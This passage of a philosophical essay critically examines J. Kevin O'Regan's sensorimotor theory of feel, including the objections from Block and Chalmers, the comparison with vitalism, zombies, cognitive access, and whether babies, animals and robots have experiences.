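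In *What is the brain doing in the sensorimotor theory?*, O'Regan and Degenaar give the word a more definite meaning. When someone carries a red object from a white room into a blue one, the light the object reflects changes drastically. The brain only needs to check whether the light falling on the object and the light it reflects are still related by the matrix for red. It doesn't need to predict the change. The person doesn't have to be moving either, just as a jeweller can exercise a skill while holding still to solder a ring.

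This is a reasonable account of seeing, but it fits dreams less easily, because the check compares two signals from the eyes and a dreamer has neither. O'Regan has to suppose that the brain can find a match when there is nothing to compare. That could happen, but he offers no evidence that it does.

Block also doubted that ordinary mental images contain enough detail for such a check. He asked readers to imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees anticlockwise and place it on top of a J. Most people can tell that the result looks like an umbrella, but Block's own image was too abstract to include a light source or to determine what would happen if he moved his head.

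He also had evidence from neuroscience. Activity in the brain's early visual areas is different during imagery and dreams than during seeing, so O'Regan was wrong to say that the brain is in the same state. And some patients who have lost the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, still have intense visual hallucinations.

O'Regan responded that an illusion can arise in two ways. The brain can wrongly detect that a law applies, or the person can be wrong about what the brain has detected. Different illusions could therefore involve different parts of the brain. This makes his theory compatible with Block's evidence, but also with almost any other pattern of brain activity, so the evidence doesn't support it.

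### The brain in a vat

Block took O'Regan's answer to mean that a brain state is enough for an experience of red, even without a body. He used the example of a brain in a vat to illustrate this, and O'Regan accepted that such a brain would experience red. Block called O'Regan's position a capitulation because Noë and Hurley would not have accepted this.

O'Regan's condition that the brain must have a record of the person's past doesn't help him much. If a brain can get into the right state by chance, it can also get a record of a past that never happened, without anyone ever having interacted with anything red.

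O'Regan still denied giving up his theory, because he equates the experience with the interaction that the brain state would normally enable. But Block's argument about what an experience of red requires is stronger, since O'Regan accepts a case in which a brain is enough. Block also never got the law he asked for. The obvious candidate is the matrix for red, but O'Regan mentions his colour work in the debate only as a promising start. Block would have objected to the matrix anyway, because it is about light and dreaming of red doesn't involve any.

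O'Regan does better at explaining why a brain state is an experience of red in particular. Block suggests that the experience has its basis in V4 and V8, two areas of the visual cortex, but only O'Regan offers a reason why activity there should feel like red. He says the activity normally enables people to deal with red surfaces. That explains what the activity is for, but it doesn't show that it has to feel like red.

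### Pain

Pain looks like an even harder case than red. Block says that feeling pain, unlike feeling softness, doesn't require any activity, real or imagined. O'Regan discusses pain, itches, hunger and other bodily feelings in *How voluntary control over information and body movements determines "what it's like"*. He sets aside the sensations that come with a pain, such as a sharp pressure on the skin or a racing heart, and asks what remains.

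Part of his answer concerns where a pain seems to be. If something is digging into a person's arm, moving the arm can change the pain at once. The pain can also change without the person doing anything, and it can stop when the object goes away. Sights and sounds behave in similar ways, so this kind of pain seems to come from outside. A headache doesn't behave like this, so it feels internal.

The rest of his answer concerns the control people lose when they are in pain. They flinch or slow down, their attention is pulled away from other things, and they feel a strong urge to make the pain stop. O'Regan says that losing control in these ways is part of what the feeling consists in, not an effect of it.

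O'Regan's account describes well how pain takes over a person's attention and behaviour, but it is less clear that it captures the hurting. An itch also causes involuntary movements, grabs attention and creates an urge to get rid of it, and O'Regan explains it in much the same way. He therefore has to distinguish the two by how people react and what they feel driven to do. A critic will say that people react differently to pains and itches because the two feel different, whereas O'Regan has to say that the difference in feeling consists in the different reactions.

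He treats hunger the same way. A lack of food changes what people want and how they are inclined to act, and he uses "hunger" to mean being mentally engaged in noticing these changes. In his view, no separate feeling of hunger produces them. He expects readers to object that they *really feel* hungry, and replies that this consists of noticing further facts, such as where the hunger seems to be and how much it takes over.

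The comparison with the sponge fits hunger rather loosely. In O'Regan's account of hunger, there is no object to press, and the interaction is mostly people keeping track of their own urges.

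## Does the comparison with life show that nothing is left to explain?

O'Regan cites a precedent for giving up the search for whatever generates feel. On the Convergent Science Network podcast, he said that biologists had already used "the same trick" on life. At the beginning of the twentieth century, vitalists thought that living things must contain a vital spirit, or *élan vital*, that animates them. Biologists gradually stopped looking for one and came to use "life" for organisms that do certain things, such as reproduce, metabolise, breathe and move. Whether a virus counts as alive became a matter of definition.

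In 2014 O'Regan explained that this worked because the mystery of life broke up into smaller problems, one for each thing that organisms do, and biologists could tackle these with ordinary physics and chemistry. He wants scientists to divide feel in the same way, into the sensorimotor laws that constitute its quality and the cognitive access that makes a person conscious of it. He thinks biology can explain both.

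He knows that some people will think this leaves out what matters most. On the podcast he imagined someone complaining that life is wonderful and poetic, and much richer than the copying of DNA. He replied that biology may not capture the poetry of life but is "pretty good science", and recommended the same attitude toward feel.

### What did the vitalists doubt?

Philosophers had used such comparisons before O'Regan. Daniel Dennett imagined a vitalist arguing for a hard problem of life, and Patricia and Paul Churchland drew similar parallels with heat and light. Chalmers answered all three in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997).

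Chalmers argued that the vitalists agreed with everyone else that what needed explaining was how living things organise themselves, adapt and reproduce. They doubted that a merely physical system could do anything so complicated, and biologists answered this doubt by finding the mechanisms. According to Chalmers, vitalists never asked why these activities come with life. "There is no distinct 'hard problem' of life," he wrote, "and there never was one." He thinks that a question about experience remains even after scientists have explained every function.

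He said much the same about heat, Levine's example of a complete explanation. Physicists haven't explained the sensation of heat, but they can reasonably leave that to scientists who are trying to explain consciousness, who can't put it off. Chalmers's point also suggests that people who think biology misses the poetry of life may mean that it leaves out the experience of being alive.

Chalmers names no actual vitalists in support of his history, and perhaps some of them did think of life as more than a set of functions. That would help O'Regan only a little, because it would show that people can wrongly feel that an explanation has left something out, but not that they are wrong about experience. Chalmers asks for an independent argument that functions are all there is to explain. He admits that he also makes an assumption, that experience is distinct from functions, and defends it on the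 grounds that most people find it obvious.

### Zombies

Chalmers also argues from zombies, which Silverman tries to rule out. A zombie is an imagined exact physical copy of a person that squeezes sponges, complains of headaches and talks about consciousness just as the person does, but has no conscious experience. According to Silverman, Chalmers claims that zombies are conceivable and infers that they are possible, even if none exist. If they are possible, the physical facts don't guarantee experience, and a complete account of what bodies and brains do would not explain why people aren't zombies. It is hard to imagine anything similar for life, because a copy of a rabbit that eats, grows, breeds and heals its wounds would be alive.

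Myin replies by accepting the first step but resisting the second. According to Silverman, Myin holds that the physical and the phenomenal are two perspectives on the same bodily activity. Myin borrows an observation from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. When one of your hands grasps the other, you can experience the grasped hand as an object or as part of your own body, but never as both at once. If experience and bodily activity are related in this way, people can easily think of the activity without the experience, even though neither can occur without the other.

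O'Regan is more direct. On the podcast, Verschure described a robot that finds objects, squeezes them and lets them go. It has sensors in its fingertips and a program that sorts objects into hard and soft. O'Regan asked for one addition: if a needle pricked the robot's finger, the prick would have to interrupt whatever else the robot was processing. Verschure said he could easily build this. When he asked whether the robot would then feel, O'Regan said yes.

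O'Regan therefore thinks that no machine could do all this and feel nothing. But someone who finds zombies conceivable will wonder why adding a needle detector would give a machine an inner life.

O'Regan had more trouble when Verschure asked what feel is for. He first said that neither life nor feel has a function, because both words just describe how organisms interact with the world. Verschure pointed out that hands have a function, and O'Regan admitted that he was "a bit stumped". The question seems easy to answer on O'Regan's own definition. If having a feel includes having one's attention seized by sudden changes, it helps animals notice danger. The question is difficult mainly for people who think feel is something more than that.

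### Seeing and remembering

O'Regan says more about the absolute question, why there is any experience at all. He argues that when people say squeezing a sponge is "like something", they mean that the sensation has presence, in that it seems real and imposes itself. Thinking about squeezing a sponge has little or no presence. He traces presence to three facts about the senses that an outside observer could check, which he calls bodiliness, insubordinateness and grabbiness.

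When a man looks at his grandmother across a kitchen table, what he sees has bodiliness because it changes at once if he turns his head or shuts his eyes. It has insubordinateness because it can also change when he hasn't moved, for example if she stands up. It has grabbiness because a sudden event, such as her dropping a plate, draws his attention whatever he was thinking about. When he remembers her the next day, turning his head doesn't change the memory, she does nothing unexpected in it, and it is unlikely to interrupt his other thoughts.

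O'Regan uses these facts to explain other differences. Signals from the muscles and joints change whenever a person moves, but they don't change independently of movement. He thinks this is why people don't feel the position of their limbs in the way they feel a touch. Blood glucose can change dramatically without attracting any attention. But obsessive thoughts seize attention, and people start to say that such thoughts have a feel.

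O'Regan gives a plausible account of how perceiving differs from thinking, but both are experiences, and the absolute question is why there is any experience at all. In 1995 Chalmers counted mental images and the stream of conscious thought as experiences, alongside sights and sounds. Remembering a grandmother feels like something, even if it is less vivid than seeing her.

### Where experiences seem to come from

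In his 2023 article *How voluntary control over information and body movements determines "what it's like"*, O'Regan reorganised this account around where an experience seems to come from (the world, the body or the mind) and its "imposingness", or how strongly it forces itself on a person.

He explains the first with bodiliness, insubordinateness and a new property, interruptibility, meaning that something can block the signal before it reaches the sense organ. Sights and sounds normally have all three properties and seem to come from outside. Music played through headphones doesn't change when the listener turns round, so it seems to be inside the head. The sense of balance responds to movement but rarely changes by itself, and people experience it as a state they are in.

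Imposingness extends the idea of grabbiness to every loss of control that O'Regan finds in pain, over movements and motivation as well as attention. A loud bang can make people freeze. A small movement at the edge of vision draws the eyes towards it, which helps people see what moved, and he thinks this constant readiness explains why a whole scene seems present at once. He says loneliness lacks imposingness, and that people experience it only when they stand back and reflect on it. Many lonely people would disagree, and it is hard to see why loneliness should differ from the obsessive thoughts he discussed in 2011.

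O'Regan treats these properties as he treats the yielding of a sponge, saying that having an exterior quality "just is having that signature". But he is more cautious than he was in 2014. He says only that the two features plausibly make up at least part of what people mean by "something it's like", and that future work may add others.

### Becoming conscious of the sponge

People often use their senses without noticing what they sense. O'Regan gives the example of someone washing dishes with a sponge while chatting to a friend. The sponge yields to the hand as usual, and a pin hidden inside it would still get the person's attention. But O'Regan says the person isn't conscious of the sponge's softness, because being conscious of it requires cognitive access.

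In 2014 O'Regan tried to define the kind of access he had in mind. He began with the idea that people are conscious of a sponge's softness when they use that softness in rational behaviour, such as planning or speaking. But someone washing dishes while absorbed in a television programme also uses it, by wiping the plate with the sponge and not the sponge with the plate. A dishwashing robot could do the same, and most people wouldn't call it conscious of the softness.

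O'Regan therefore requires *higher-order* access, an idea he borrows from theories on which a mental state is conscious if the person has a thought about being in it. The robot would have to know what it was doing, and know it in a wider context. For example, it might be able to turn its attention to the noise of the television or the tiredness in its limbs, or reflect that there were more dishes than usual and that it would rather be reading a book. Displaying a message that it was checking for softness wouldn't be enough, since a simple dishwashing program could do that automatically.

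He then raised an objection to his own account, that knowing a fact isn't the same as feeling something, since someone can learn from a book that a sponge is soft. He answered that a person squeezing a sponge has access to many other facts, such as that the softness comes through touch and through these particular fingers, and that the interaction has the three marks of presence. Grabbiness also gives the sponge some control over the person's thinking, which a fact in a book doesn't have. He concluded that phenomenal consciousness involves "nothing more" than being able to gain conscious access to facts like these.

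This defines consciousness using the word "conscious". O'Regan could write "higher-order" instead, but one could then ask why having access to any number of facts should feel like anything. Even if nobody could have an experience without such access, experience might still involve something more. Chalmers makes this point against Dennett with an example from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. Taking away a colour's hue arguably leaves nothing important, but colours also have brightness and saturation.

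### Does access explain experience?

Block thinks that O'Regan's account of access assumes what it is meant to explain. In their debate, Block argued that anyone who grasps a sensorimotor law must grasp it in some particular way. A machine or an alien might grasp it without having any experience. If people grasp it in a way that already involves experience, such as mental imagery, that experience remains unexplained. Block adds that Chalmers and the philosopher Alvin Goldman raised the same point in a discussion of O'Regan's work at New York University in autumn 2010.

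O'Regan replied that through access people only learn what kind of experience they are having, while "the phenomenality itself resides in the actual doing". This avoids the circle, but the absent-minded dishwasher is also squeezing the sponge. If squeezing is enough for experience, there is something it is like to squeeze the sponge even when the person isn't conscious of doing so. If access is also needed, Block's objection applies again.

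Daniel Hutto and Myin would drop access and keep only the sensorimotor laws. According to O'Regan, they see his appeal to access as a surrender to theories that explain the mind by internal representations. He suggests that people might also take this position because they think that the dishwasher does feel the sponge in some sense, or that newborn babies and frogs have experiences without thinking much.

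O'Regan accepts that access itself may turn out to be a kind of interaction, but he insists that the theory needs it, because plants, thermostats, the immune system and missile guidance systems all obey sensorimotor laws and "surely they do not feel anything". He doesn't think requiring complexity or flexibility would help, because economies have both and presumably feel nothing, and nobody can say why either should create a feel.

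The same question applies to higher-order access. O'Regan's confidence about thermostats is also awkward for him, because if definition settles which things feel, it is unclear what he is sure of before he has chosen the definition. He can reply that he is only following ordinary usage of the word "feel", but people also say that newborn babies feel pain, and he is prepared to overrule them.

Silverman divides the absolute question into which physical things are conscious and how anything physical can be conscious at all. He still uses cognitive access for the first question, which he thinks is easier, because access distinguishes an attentive driver from an absent-minded one. He tries to answer the second with his own argument that zombies are impossible.

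Silverman also simplifies the requirement. In his version, a driver consciously sees the red car in front if she is ready to think or talk about it, even if she isn't ready to think "I see a red car". He understands this readiness as an ability of the whole person, acquired by learning to use language with others. He suggests that animals without language may have another kind of consciousness if they can control their attention to plan ahead.

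Silverman's division seems right, and it makes O'Regan's claim that there is "nothing more" hard to defend. Even if O'Regan had found a perfect test for which creatures are conscious, Chalmers could accept it and still ask why the creatures that pass have experiences.

### Babies, animals and machines

Higher-order access depends on mental abilities that vary with age and species, so O'Regan infers that consciousness comes in degrees, with less in children and still less in newborn babies and animals. He accepts the "uncomfortable conclusion" that these creatures don't consciously experience pain as human adults do, "if at all". He says that people need to find other reasons for their ethical practices, and he doesn't conclude that doctors may withhold anaesthetics from babies.

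O'Regan sounded more generous in 2011, when he said on the Convergent Science Network podcast that it would be "sort of racist" to deny feel to animals or other agents whose interactions have bodiliness, insubordinateness and grabbiness. A slug might meet that condition but would probably fail the one he set in 2014.

His views on robots changed in a similar way. The Terminator makes plans and holds conversations, so it might satisfy both conditions. But Verschure's squeezing robot, which O'Regan said would feel, is much like the dishwashing robot that he later said was not conscious of softness. He could say that the squeezing robot has a feel without being conscious of it. In 2014, however, he rejected the idea of a basic feel that requires no cognition, and sorting objects into hard and soft probably doesn't involve enough cognition.

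The comparison with life is least convincing for babies. Biologists can know everything a virus does and leave open whether to call it alive, since nothing important depends on the answer. But suppose a surgeon wonders whether a newborn feels the scalpel. O'Regan can tell the surgeon how the baby's movements, attention and motivation change, and how much access the baby has to those changes. The surgeon would still want to know whether it hurts, and deciding how to use the word "feel" would not settle that.

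### Are the critics afraid of machines?

O'Regan thinks that fear explains much of the resistance to his approach. In 2014 he wrote that people once felt threatened by the idea that life might be just chemistry, and are now threatened by the idea that feel is a way of interacting with the world, because machines can interact with it too. He believes that people unconsciously keep the concept of consciousness vague to protect the last thing that sets them apart from machines. He thinks many scientists do this too, even some who work on robots and artificial intelligence.

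O'Regan offers no evidence that his critics are motivated by fear, and the suggestion doesn't fit his best-known opponent, David Chalmers, who isn't trying to keep experience out of machines. In 1995 Chalmers proposed a principle of "organizational invariance", on which a machine organised in the same way as a human brain, down to a fine enough level of detail, would have the same experiences. Even if every critic were afraid, that would only explain why they want O'Regan to be wrong. It wouldn't show that their objections are mistaken.
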